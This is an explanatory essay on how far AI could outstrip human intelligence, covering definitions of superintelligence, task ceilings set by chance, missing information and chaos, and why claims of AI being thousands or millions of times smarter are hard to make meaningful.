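# Will AI Be Vastly Superior to Human Intelligence? How Chance, Missing Information and Differences Between Domains Limit Its Lead

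## What would it mean for AI to be vastly superior, and what could limit it?

An AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks is usually called a superintelligence. In an early definition, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described it as an intellect that far surpasses the most capable people in almost every field, and he counted social skills and wisdom as well as creativity in science (*How Long Before Superintelligence?*, 1998). He left open what such an intellect runs on and whether it is conscious, but he excluded companies and the scientific community. Scientists together can do things that no single person can, but nobody can hold a conversation with "the scientific community", and in many fields such a body does much worse than one human brain.

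Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind have since proposed a more demanding definition in *From AGI to ASI*. The system must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and must finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. The imagined experts have only the technology of 2010, so they cannot build a superintelligence to do the work for them. AlphaGo, a program that beat the best players of the board game Go, does not meet either definition because it can only play Go.

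These definitions leave the size of the lead mostly open. Some people expect AI to become thousands or millions of times more intelligent than humans. Others expect a huge lead in some domains and hardly any in the rest. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* separates the question of how much more capable than humans AI can become from the question of how easily it could get there. This distinction is useful because people often argue about speed when they actually disagree about the size of the lead.

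### Ahead in nearly everything, or only in places

Mowshowitz (2026), in *The Three AI Pills*, expects AI to do approximately everything better than any person within the lifetimes of people now alive, except for work that inherently calls for a human and some odd corner cases. He describes a system that has every mental ability found in any human, has access to all human knowledge, and runs in parallel, much faster and more cheaply than a person. He thinks this system would outclass everyone and win any open competition, even without exotic new powers. He accepts that physical limits exist, but objects to inferring from "there is some upper bound" that "we are at or near the upper bound".

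Others share his view. Genewein and colleagues consider it unlikely that AI will level off near human intelligence, at least if one counts large groups of AIs working together. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI to start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years and the resulting models to make today's calculations about what AI cannot do irrelevant.

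Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. They don't expect AI capabilities to stop rising. But they argue that machines far outperform people at chess because it rewards fast calculation, and that few real-world tasks do. In many other tasks, they say, much of the error comes from randomness in the events themselves, and trained people already come close to the smallest achievable error. They give two examples, forecasting geopolitical events such as elections and persuading people to act against their own interest, and predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at either. They acknowledge some uncertainty in this prediction, because people have well-known minor failings, such as limited patience or overconfidence, and it is unclear how much of a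 lead AI could gain by lacking them.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) repeats this argument for "many practical cognitive tasks". But it grants that neural networks may find things people have missed, such as the molecular factors behind different cancers, where good data exist and the phenomenon has some structure to find.

Part of the dispute is about whom to compare AI with. Mowshowitz mostly compares it with an unaided person, while Narayanan and Kapoor compare it with people who use AI and deny that it is more intelligent than those people in any useful sense. Both sides can be right about the same task, because an AI might beat every unaided expert and still do little better than a team of experts who use it. In chess, however, Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that a person working with an AI can hardly do better than defer to it.

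### Faster, more numerous, better

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes three kinds of superior mind. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and does best on jobs that split into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, just as humans can do work that is beyond other animals. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, illustrates similar distinctions with a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

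It matters whether people mean superiority in speed, numbers or quality. Suppose the task is to find a fact on the internet. Someone who works at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time. Ten people searching side by side finish only somewhat sooner than one, unless they find a clever way to divide the search. According to the guide, there is no obvious way to multiply quality by ten, which makes it hard to put a single number on AI's lead.

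Digital minds could have all of these advantages at once. More computing power lets them think faster, and Genewein and colleagues point out that operators can copy them along with their memories, so the other copies can soon know what one has learned. Bostrom argues that each kind of superintelligence could eventually create the others, so in the long run they could all do the same things. In the short run, each kind faces different obstacles. For example, a mind that thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait for a seed to sprout, and a thousand copies of a mind can't guess the next roll of a die any better than one copy can.

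### Headroom and ceilings

A task's ceiling is the best performance any mind could reach with the information it has. Headroom is the gap between the best human performance and that ceiling. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) describes two ways headroom can be small.

A task can be so easy or so hard that the best human and the greatest conceivable mind get nearly the same score. People already do some easy tasks almost perfectly. In tic-tac-toe, for example, a careful child can force a draw against any opponent. Other tasks are so hard that even a superintelligence would do badly. Heninger and Johnson give the example of forecasting the weather more than about ten days ahead, when small errors in the starting measurements have grown so much that historical averages are more accurate than the simulation.

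Heninger and Johnson believe that many other tasks still leave plenty of room for improvement. A reader who replied to *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* on the forum LessWrong thought the essay conflated two claims. An AI that matched ten trillion unusually smart and conscientious people, each running at a hundred times human speed, would not know everything, but its lead over humanity would still be enormous.

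So AI could have a very large lead overall even if some tasks have low ceilings, and the argument has to go task by task. This is hard because human performance alone doesn't show where a ceiling is. If all the experts in a field score about the same, they may have reached the ceiling, or they may all share a weakness. Anyone can work out perfect play for tic-tac-toe and check it, but nobody can do the same for elections.

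### Where ceilings come from

Even a very capable mind can be limited by chance, missing facts, the amount of computation a problem requires, and the time it takes to act in the world. These limits should be considered separately because they have different remedies, and one of them has no remedy.

Chance is the hardest limit to overcome. On the standard reading of physics, no prior fact determines when a particular radioactive atom will decay. A better mind can learn the odds, but more thought can't improve its prediction beyond that.

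Sometimes the answer exists but the reasoner doesn't have it, as when a doctor lacks a blood test result or a card player can't see an opponent's hand. Good reasoning helps up to a point. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) separates the ability to calculate the best choice from the ability to judge realistically what might be true. Raw computing power provides the first, but it does not by itself stop someone from taking a huge range of absurd possibilities seriously. The paper suggests that intelligence in the broad sense is largely the skill of judging which possibilities are realistic. But even a doctor who does this perfectly still needs the blood test to find out which of them is true.

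Limits on computation matter even when an AI has all the relevant information. In chess nothing is hidden or random, yet perfect play would require searching through more possible games than any computer could get through. Genewein and colleagues conclude that not even a superintelligence will play provably perfect chess. They add that this may hardly matter, since programs play extremely well using shortcuts that need a tiny fraction of the computation. Mathematical limits like this rule out perfect performance far more often than excellent performance, and for most problems of interest nobody knows in advance how good the shortcuts can get. Some problems can't be solved with any amount of computation. For example, no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop running. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, derives a related result, that no algorithmic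 agent can verify in every case how far ahead its own predictions hold.

The time needed to learn from real-world trials could also limit AI's lead. AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo, taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but Narayanan and Kapoor note that this took more than two decades, because a mistake on the road can kill someone and developers could not simply scale up the practice. Drug trials and experiments with economic policy are similarly hard to speed up. Simulation could avoid the delay, but it often isn't accurate enough for living organisms or whole economies. Mowshowitz grants that some things will still take real time, but he quotes Jack Gallagher's reply that as intelligence gets cheaper, far more of the available experiments can run in parallel. This is a good reply when the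 experiments are independent, but less so when each one depends on the result of the last.

### A coin that lands heads 60% of the time

Much of the argument depends on distinguishing chance from missing facts. Irreducible, or aleatoric, uncertainty remains no matter how well someone reasons or how much they could in practice observe. More data or better reasoning would remove reducible, or epistemic, uncertainty. Incomplete information is a looser term for lacking relevant facts, whether or not one could get them.

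The Brier score measures the accuracy of forecasts. It is the average squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster with perfect foresight scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Now take a bent coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The best forecaster knows this and says 60% before every toss. On six tosses in ten the coin lands heads and the squared error is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. On the other four it is (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36. The average is

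0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24.

Someone who knows nothing about the coin and says 50% scores 0.25. So complete knowledge of the odds is worth one hundredth of a point. A little algebra explains why. If the true chance is p and the forecast is f, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The left-hand term is the coin's randomness, which is 0.24 here whatever the forecast. The right-hand term is the forecaster's error about the odds. For someone who says 50%, it is 0.01, and a few hundred practice tosses would remove most of it. For someone who says 90%, it is 0.09, and the total of 0.33 is worse than the 0.25 they would get by knowing nothing about the coin and saying 50%.

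A mind a million times greater than the best forecaster would also say 60% and score 0.24, unless it could observe something about the toss. With a fast camera that catches the coin leaving the thumb, it might put the chance of heads at 90% on five tosses in eight and at 10% on the other three. The coin would still land heads 60% of the time overall, but the mind's score would improve from 0.24 to 0.09. An ordinary mind with the same camera and a table of past results could do as well.

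So the boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on what someone can measure. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) also uses a coin toss, and concludes that the distinction is unambiguous only within a chosen model of the situation. *JUCAL* (2026) defines aleatoric uncertainty as the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew the true probabilities exactly, and notes that measuring additional features can shrink it. Better theory can also shrink it. According to *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), what one model treats as noise can turn out to be structure in a richer model.

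More data of the same kind may not help, however. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) describes ignorance that no amount of data from the usual source would remove, but a single observation from another source would. For example, a hospital that gives every patient the same drug can't learn from its own records how patients do without it, no matter how many records it keeps.

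The claim that people are already near the limit in forecasting or persuasion combines two claims. The first is that the best people already extract nearly everything from the information they have, and the second is that nobody, AI included, could get much better information. An AI that reads every local newspaper in every language might refute the second claim even if the first is true.

### Being more accurate and achieving more

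The points above concern how close a mind can come to the right answer, which is different from the results it can achieve. Another reader of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* objected that people have never dealt with the weather by prediction alone, but also find ways to cope with whatever comes. Similarly, a good pinball player doesn't calculate the ball's path far ahead but keeps the ball where the flippers can control it. On this view, intelligence is mainly the ability to steer events, and a clever planner picks plans that don't depend on predicting the unpredictable. Narayanan and Kapoor, on the other side of the debate, make a similar distinction. They argue that the important thing is power, the ability to change one's environment, and that humans owe theirs more to technology than to raw intelligence.

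A forecaster's accuracy doesn't always show how much it can achieve. Astronomers predict eclipses to the second but can't change when they happen. A small gain in accuracy can also make a large difference to results. If the bent coin lands heads 60% of the time, a forecaster who says 60% beats one who says 50% by only 0.01 on the Brier score. But if someone offers even odds on every toss, the forecaster who knows to bet on heads gains an average of 20 cents per dollar staked. No forecaster, however intelligent, could pick a better side without a camera to observe the toss.

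## Can a machine be a million times more intelligent than a person?

Some of the best-known predictions about AI's lead include a number. Masayoshi Son, chief executive of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, expects superintelligence to be 10,000 times more intelligent than humans. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects human intelligence to grow a millionfold by 2045. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, points out that a data centre has millions of times a brain's power, weight and signal speed, but he doesn't put a number on intelligence. These numbers refer to different things, and most of them don't measure intelligence.

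### Ten thousand, a million, a billion

Son (2024) wrote in a letter to shareholders, *Realizing Artificial Super Intelligence (ASI) for the Evolution of Humanity*, that superintelligence would be 10,000 times more intelligent than humans and would arrive in about ten years. He didn't explain how he arrived at the figure. At SoftBank's annual meeting the same day, he said AI would be one to ten times smarter than humans by 2030 and 10,000 times smarter by 2035 (AI News, 2024).

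It isn't clear which human Son was comparing AI with. AI News reports that he described a genius as up to ten times more capable than an average person. But Daniel (2024), in *SoftBank's billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth to create artificial superintelligence*, reported the claim as 10,000 times smarter than the most intelligent person. Together, these figures would make the AI up to 100,000 times smarter than an average person. Son seems to be using the number to mean "enormously".

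One of Son's uses of the number is easier to test. He wrote that superintelligence could reduce traffic accidents to a ten-thousandth of today's level. That ratio has a clear meaning because accidents can be counted from zero. Around 1.2 million people die on the world's roads each year, so the same reduction in deaths would leave about 120. But this is a prediction about road safety, which also depends on brakes, road design and how many cars have the new system. A car that noticed hazards half a second sooner might avoid a large share of crashes without being thousands of times more intelligent than a human driver.

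Son has since brought his date forward. In a June 2026 interview with CNBC, he said that AI models were beginning to design their successors, which would become "exponentially smarter than all of us" (Quartz, 2026). A Romanian account of the interview, Income Magazine's *Şeful SoftBank spune că următorul model OpenAI este proiectat de inteligenţa artificială*, adds that he now expects superintelligence within two years. It also reports a much smaller multiple than before, with Son saying that over the next few years AI would overtake people in 70% to 80% of fields and could be ten times as capable as an ordinary person in many of those. In his shareholder letter from the same month, *Leading ASI's Four Key Areas to Become the No. 1 Platform Provider*, Son (2026) gives no multiple and says only that AI will far surpass human intelligence.

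Kurzweil's claim is about people who have merged with machines. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he predicts that nanotechnology will extend our brains with layers of virtual neurons in the cloud. This would give people millions of times the computational power they were born with, and he expects their intelligence to expand so much that it is hard to comprehend. The figure in that passage refers to computing power, but on the book's jacket and in the summary in Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, intelligence itself grows a millionfold. In interviews he has also used a figure of a billion, applying it to human intelligence in Time's *10 Questions for Ray Kurzweil* and to the whole civilization of humans and machines in an interview with WNYC Studios.

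Computing power and intelligence can grow at very different rates. Kurzweil calculated that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when he wrote the book as it did in 2005. AI improved enormously over those years, partly because computing became cheaper. But a computer that runs the same chess program 11,200 times faster doesn't play 11,200 times better, and it isn't clear what "11,200 times better" would mean.

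### A brain and a data centre

In Google DeepMind's podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg called the brain a mobile processor that weighs a few pounds and compared its physical properties with those of a large data centre.

| | Brain | Data centre | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 20 watts | 200 megawatts | 10 million |
| Weight | a few pounds | several million pounds | about 1 million |
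| Signal speed | 30 metres a second | 300,000 kilometres a second | 10 million |
| Signals or cycles per second | 100 to 200 | 10 billion | 50 to 100 million |

More cautious figures give similar results. Light travels about 3 million times faster than signals in the fastest nerve fibres, which move at about 100 metres a second. A chip with 2 billion clock cycles a second goes through 10 million cycles between firings of a neuron that fires 200 times a second.

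If a machine did everything a human mind does, only a million times faster, it would do a year's worth of human thinking in about 32 seconds, because a year has about 31.6 million seconds. At 10,000 times human speed, it would take about 53 minutes. How much the machine could achieve in that time would depend partly on how long it had to wait for experiments.

Components that are a million times faster than neurons don't make the whole mind a million times faster. In one clock cycle, each circuit on a chip does one tiny step, while a brain's roughly 200 trillion connections all work at the same time. A computer may therefore need a huge number of cycles to do what the brain does between two firings of a neuron.

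The time a signal takes also depends on how far it has to travel. A signal at 30 metres a second crosses a brain 15 centimetres wide in 5 thousandths of a second. A signal at the speed of light crosses a data centre 300 metres wide in a millionth of a second. So the signal in the data centre travels 10 million times faster but gets from one end to the other only 5,000 times faster. Engineers can shorten the distances, but they can't make signals travel faster than light.

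The power ratio measures how much a mind consumes, so a machine that uses ten million times as much electricity as a brain may be ten million times as wasteful. Multiplying the ratios together would also be a mistake, because much of the electricity is used to sustain the high clock speed.

Even a real millionfold gain in computation can have a modest effect. Suppose a chess program examines every possible continuation and each position allows about thirty moves. Looking one move further ahead takes thirty times as much work, and looking four moves further takes 810,000 times as much. In the same time, a computer a million times faster could therefore search about four moves further, two by each player. Genewein and colleagues argue more generally that giving a brute-force search more computation fails in nearly every realistic domain, and that the breakthroughs came from searching more cleverly.

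Higher bandwidth might even be a disadvantage. Genewein and colleagues relate an argument by Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, that people form deep and abstract models of the world partly because they communicate so slowly. A machine that can exchange raw data very quickly has less need for such abstractions and may not develop them. This may not be a serious obstacle, since models trained on human writing do seem to pick up many human abstractions, but bandwidth is still only indirectly related to understanding.

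Legg's conclusion is more modest than the table might suggest. He infers that human intelligence is not the upper limit, and expects AI to go far beyond it in reasoning and many other domains. In the same interview, he asks whether there are abilities at which even a superintelligence would not be much better than people, perhaps because of the computation those abilities require. The physical comparison supports his inference fairly well, but it doesn't show how far above the human level a machine could go. If a brain can do what it does on 20 watts, it would be surprising if nothing better were possible on 200 megawatts.

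### More copies, but not much more speed

Jacob Cannell, who writes on brains and AI hardware, argues that it is much easier to make more copies of machines of this kind than to make them faster. He starts with the memory a brain-sized network needs. A 2021 graphics chip, the kind of chip that runs most AI, could do roughly as many operations per second as a brain, but it had less than a thousandth of the memory needed to store the strengths of all the brain's connections. So holding one brain-sized network takes about a thousand chips.

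For each moment of simulated thought, those chips have to fetch every connection strength from memory, which takes most of the time and energy. But once a chip has fetched a number, it can use it for many copies of the network at once with little extra time or energy. Buying more chips, even a million, therefore mostly lets you run more copies. A thousand chips, for example, can run about a thousand copies at human speed, but they can't run one copy a thousand times faster, because they would have to fetch everything a thousand times as often.

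Cannell estimates that the thousand copies would need about a megawatt of power, or one kilowatt each. At that rate, Legg's 200-megawatt data centre could run 200,000 minds, though each would think at about the speed of a person.

He also argues that neurons are so slow because running a circuit faster uses more energy, and evolution had to keep the brain's energy use low. By his estimate, a brain that ran at a billion steps a second would give off about 10 megawatts of heat, and if it stayed the same size it would be hotter than the surface of the sun.

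There are several good replies to this. Electricity is cheap compared with expert labour, so companies might pay a thousand times more per thought to get it sooner. They can also carry the heat away to a cooling surface much larger than the processor. And AI need not copy the brain's methods. Neurons are too slow to carry out a thousand steps in a row when an animal has to react within a second, so evolution could never have used a method that needs that many steps, but a chip could. Similarly, aeroplanes fly faster than birds without matching their efficiency. These replies make large gains in speed plausible, but they don't restore the full factor of a million.

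Current models fit Cannell's argument reasonably well. Language models typically write a few dozen to a few hundred words a second, while people speak two or three. So the models are perhaps ten to a hundred times faster, although their chips run millions of cycles for each time a neuron fires. Their operators also serve enormous numbers of conversations at once.

AI models read much faster than people. Genewein and colleagues note that today's models can take in several books in seconds. At 240 words a minute, a person needs nearly 17 hours to read three 80,000-word books. A model that reads them in ten seconds is 6,000 times faster. It can do this because it processes many words at once, using each number it fetches from memory for all of them. When it writes, it has to finish one word before it starts the next. The speed advantage is in the thousands when work can be split into parts done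 at the same time, but much smaller when each step depends on the one before.

Many tasks mix the two. Genewein and colleagues mention a project that converted Bun, a program with about 500,000 lines of code, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Such a job could easily take a team of programmers many months. But agents can convert much of the code separately, file by file, so the short time reflects the number of agents more than how fast any one of them thinks.

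The cost of computing for an AI task could realistically fall by a factor of a million. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and more efficient algorithms reduce the computing cost of a fixed task to a quarter or less each year. After ten years at that rate, the task would cost about a millionth as much, because 4 to the tenth power is 1,048,576. A job that takes a billion dollars of computing today would then cost just under a thousand dollars. The same budget could also pay for a million times as many copies of today's best systems, but each copy would be no more intelligent than those systems are now.

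Total computing power could grow even more. Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly growth of 1.5 times from hardware, 2.5 times from investment and 3 times from better algorithms, and round the result down to tenfold a year, or ten billion times over a decade. They leave open how much this would improve abilities. If abilities grow in proportion to computing power, they grow exponentially. If each tenfold increase in computing power adds one equal step in ability, a millionfold increase adds six steps and a ten-billionfold increase adds ten.

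### Why nobody can multiply an IQ

We can say that one thing is twice another only if we measure both on a ratio scale, which has equal units and a zero that means "none". Length, money and the number of accidents all qualify, so one rope can be twice as long as another. An ordinal scale gives only an order, such as first, second and third place in a race, and finishing first rather than third doesn't mean running three times as fast. Temperature in degrees Celsius has equal units but an arbitrary zero, so a day at 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as one at 10 degrees. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 68 and 50.

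IQ is basically a ranking. Test-makers compare a person with others of the same age and convert the person's position into a number, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15. An IQ of 130 means someone did better than about 98% of people. It doesn't mean they are 30% more intelligent than average, and an IQ of zero wouldn't mean they had no intelligence. An IQ of about 195 already corresponds to one person in eight billion, roughly the world's population, so an IQ of a million would have no meaning as a rank among people.

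Counting correct answers doesn't solve the problem, even though a count has a true zero, because the ratio between two scores depends on how hard the test is. Suppose a person solves 10 of 100 hard problems and a machine solves 90, which is nine times as many. On an easier test, the same person and machine, with the same abilities, might solve 90 and 99, which is a ratio of only 1.1.

The Elo rating, which measures strength at chess and other games, also lacks a meaningful zero. It turns the difference d between two players' ratings into the stronger player's expected score, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half:

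expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A chess player with a 200-point rating lead has an expected score of 0.76, and one with a 400-point lead has an expected score of 0.91. These predictions depend only on the difference between the two ratings, so a rating of 3,000 doesn't mean a player is twice as good as one rated 1,500. If the chess federation added 1,000 points to everyone's rating, the predictions would stay the same, but the ratio between those two players' ratings would fall from 2 to 1.6.

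We can still get a ratio from Elo ratings by comparing the scores that two players expect against each other. A player rated 400 points higher expects to score 10 times as much as the opponent, and one rated 2,400 points higher expects to score a million times as much. This is a valid use of "a million times", but it describes results against one opponent. The 2,400-point lead could consist of six steps of 400 points, with the player at each step expected to outscore the one below by ten to one. Some games, such as tic-tac-toe, don't allow a lead that large.

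### A score with a top

In 2007 Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence that doesn't depend on comparisons with people. Roughly, an agent's intelligence is its average success over all the tasks that a computer could in principle present, with more weight on simple tasks than on complicated ones. In symbols,

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, meaning a task and the world in which the agent faces it. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024. Σ means that we add up the results for all environments.

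Suppose an agent expects a reward of 0.8 in an environment with a weight of 1/4, and 0.4 in one with a weight of 1/8. These environments add 0.2 and 0.05 to its score. The score has infinitely many such terms, but the weights shrink so quickly that they add up to at most 1. No reward exceeds 1 either, so no agent, however intelligent, can score above 1.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised, has the highest possible score. It considers every computable explanation of its observations, gives more credence to the simpler ones, and picks the actions with the highest expected long-run reward. It doesn't do best in every environment, and Genewein and colleagues note that a specialised algorithm may beat it on a particular set of tests, but no agent has a higher weighted average across environments. No computer can run AIXI, though programs can approximate it. The simplest approximations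 need rapidly growing amounts of computation for each equal gain in score.

*From AGI to ASI*, whose authors include Legg and Hutter, uses this measure to lay out a continuum. A system at the level of the median person counts as human-level general AI, superintelligence is much further along, and AIXI is at the far end. Genewein and colleagues say they don't use the score literally, and they don't assign a number to humans or superintelligence.

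A machine could have a million times the human score only if people score less than a millionth of what AIXI does. If people achieve even a tenth of AIXI's score, which is the highest possible, no mind can score more than ten times as high as they do. Nobody knows the human score, because nobody can calculate the sum. Simple environments carry most of the weight, but that doesn't necessarily mean people score well, because an environment with a very short program can still baffle a person.

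The ratio depends on where we set zero here too. Some environments give a reward whatever the agent does, so an agent that acts at random scores above zero. Suppose it scores 0.4, a person scores 0.5 and a machine scores 0.6. The machine's score is 1.2 times the person's, but its gain over the random agent is twice the person's.

It may be more useful to compare how far a person and a machine each fall short of a perfect score. On a test with a maximum of 1, suppose a person scores 0.9 and a machine scores 0.9999999. The machine's score is only 1.11 times the person's, but its shortfall is a million times smaller. For someone who designs aircraft or gives anaesthetics, the shortfall probably matters more than the score. Son's claim about traffic accidents is a comparison of shortfalls.

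This also weakens the argument that intelligence has an asymptotic upper limit, which better minds approach ever more slowly without passing. Any score with a maximum must show this pattern, with smaller and smaller gains as a system goes from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999. But each of those steps removes nine tenths of the remaining errors, so measured by the proportion of errors removed, the system is improving as fast as ever. The flattening may therefore be due more to the scale than to any limit on intelligence. Even a real limit could be far above human level. Genewein and colleagues list several that physics imposes, such as the energy needed to erase information and the amount of information that fits into a given space. They add that such limits don't make it easy to predict whether a superintelligence could do any particular thing, such as cure ageing.

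The Legg-Hutter score may also average over the wrong tasks. Most computable worlds look nothing like ours, and success in them may be of little use here. Genewein and colleagues accept that one could limit the measure to tasks that interest people, but someone would then have to choose them. The weights also depend on the programming language used to write the shortest programs. In theory this makes only a limited difference, but Genewein and colleagues think it may matter in practice.

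### Whether intelligence has a size

A more basic objection is that intelligence has no single dimension, so it makes no sense to call one mind greater than another. One person may be gifted at languages, for example, and another at mathematics. The technology writer Kevin Kelly has used this objection to argue against general superiority of any kind. Legg partly agrees, saying in the Google DeepMind interview that machine intelligence can't be put on a single dimension and that every definition of superintelligence he has come up with has had some significant problem.

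The lack of a single dimension of intelligence can't by itself rule out machines that are more intelligent than people. *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, a 2017 parody by Ben Garfinkel, Miles Brundage and colleagues, applies the same reasoning to size. It claims to prove that machines can never be larger than humans, because size has no agreed definition and one person may be taller while another is heavier. The argument fails for size, since cargo ships are larger than people.

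I'd put the limits of this reply in terms of whales and giraffes.

A blue whale is about 15 times as long as a person and nearly 2,000 times as heavy. It is larger by every measure, but how many times larger depends on the measure. For a giraffe and an elephant, even which one is larger depends on the measure, since the giraffe is taller but the elephant is heavier.

So the parody works well as a defence of superintelligence, which by definition is ahead in nearly everything. It gives much less support to Son's figure of 10,000. It also doesn't settle whether a system with an uneven profile is more intelligent than a person. The systems Legg described in late 2025 spoke some 150 languages, which no person does, but were poor at learning new skills over a long period and at reasoning about what was in a picture. Two people could agree on every fact about such a system and still disagree about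 whether it was more intelligent than a person, because one cared more about the languages and the other about the learning.

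## How far ahead can any mind predict when chance and chaos are at work?

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could analyse all this information. He wrote that nothing would be uncertain to it and that it would see the future as clearly as the past. He thought astronomy gave people a faint idea of this intelligence, since they could already calculate where the planets would be. If the rest of the world is as predictable as the planets, a mind much better than ours should be able to predict almost anything much further ahead than we can.

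Chaos is the main reason to doubt that a sufficiently intelligent mind could predict arbitrarily far ahead. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially, even when strict laws leave nothing to chance. Laplace's imagined intelligence escapes this problem only because it knows the starting state exactly. A mind that knows it almost exactly can make good predictions only until its small initial error grows too large. Heninger and Johnson base most of their case for low ceilings on prediction on this growth of error.

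### How much time precision buys

Suppose a forecaster's initial error is ε and it grows at a rate λ. After a time t, the error is ε × e^(λt). The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size Δ, such as the range over which the system normally varies. Solving for the time gives

T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/ε).

T is the prediction horizon, the time after which a forecast is no better than the system's long-run averages. Because of the logarithm, it grows very slowly as measurements improve. If errors double every day, measuring twice as precisely extends the forecast by one day. Each extra correct digit adds about 3.3 days, so measuring a thousand times more precisely adds about ten days, and a million times more precisely adds about twenty.

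Better reasoning can't change λ, which is a property of the system. λ varies enormously from one system to another. The orbits of the inner planets are chaotic too, but an error in predicting them takes about five million years to grow nearly threefold, so astronomers can ignore chaos when they predict eclipses.

A slightly wrong theory or a computer's rounding of numbers also adds errors during the calculation, and these grow as measurement errors do.

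### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Jeffrey Heninger works through an example for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Three disks are arranged in a triangle on a flat, frictionless table, and a ball bounces between them at constant speed. Each disk has a radius R of 2 centimetres, and the gap L between any two disks is at least 5 centimetres. The aim is to keep the ball between the disks for as long as possible.

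Imagine two balls that travel side by side, a tiny distance d apart. They hit the curved edge of a disk at slightly different points, where the edge faces in slightly different directions. The difference in angle is at least d/R, and reflection doubles it. By the time the balls have crossed the gap to the next disk, the distance between them is at least

L × 2d/R = 5 × 2d/2 = 5d.

So the distance grows at least fivefold with each bounce. If it starts at the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, 12 bounces multiply it by about 244 million, to 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball hits the next disk in the centre, the other misses it completely.

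A player who can aim to within a millimetre loses track of the ball after two bounces. Aiming to within an atom's width is ten million times more precise, but it lets the player track the ball for only ten more bounces. Another millionfold improvement would add fewer than nine, because nine bounces multiply an error by nearly two million.

Heninger argues that no intelligence could predict a pinball's path beyond 12 bounces, because of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. Under this principle, the more definite an object's position is, the less definite its velocity can be. But the effect is tiny for something as heavy as a pinball. If an 80-gram ball's position is definite to within an atom's width, the uncertainty in its velocity can be so small that it would take hundreds of thousands of years to shift the ball by another atom's width. Quantum uncertainty becomes a serious obstacle only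 at around 10⁻¹⁷ metres, ten million times smaller than an atom.

This correction raises the limit from 12 bounces to about 22. In practice, heat would interfere sooner, since it makes the atoms in the ball and disks vibrate constantly. Heninger's general point still holds, because correcting even a ten-million-fold error in the best possible precision adds only ten bounces.

Quantum mechanics doesn't remove the limit either. It describes the ball as a small packet of waves, which spreads with each bounce at the same rate as the error in the ordinary calculation. Eventually the waves cover the whole table, and the theory gives only the probability of finding the ball in each place. Chaos has amplified the uncertainty from a scale far below the atom to the size of the table, and on the standard reading of physics it can't be reduced.

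### Why weather forecasts may stop at two weeks

Weather is a better test of the limits of prediction than an imaginary pinball table, because meteorologists forecast it every day and soon find out whether they were right. The idea of a two-week limit on weather forecasts goes back to 1966, when Jule Charney and colleagues found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled about every five days.

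In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave a reason to think that better measurements could never push forecasts past a fixed limit. He argued that small errors in the atmosphere grow faster than large ones, so each halving of the initial error extends the forecast by less time than the one before. If one halving added two days, the next one day, the next half a day, and so on, infinitely many halvings would add only four days in total. In ordinary chaos, each halving adds the same amount of time, so the forecast horizon has no fixed maximum. Many meteorologists reserve the term "butterfly effect" for the stronger kind of chaos that Lorenz described.

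Selz and Craig describe the physics of this in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* Tiny errors grow extremely fast in storms and heavy rain, and make the pattern of clouds unpredictable within 6 to 12 hours. The errors then spread outwards through waves in the air, and after about two weeks they affect even the largest weather systems.

Selz and Craig tested this with ICON, a conventional weather model that solves the equations of physics. They reduced the initial error in steps, from today's level to a thousandth of it. The range of useful forecasts grew steadily until the error reached about a tenth of today's level. Further reductions helped less and less, and the range levelled off at 12 to 13 days. The limit depends on how much error a user will accept, and other simulations have put it at about 15 to 20 days. But better observations could still extend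 forecasts by several days before the gains start to shrink.

### Thirty-three days, with hindsight

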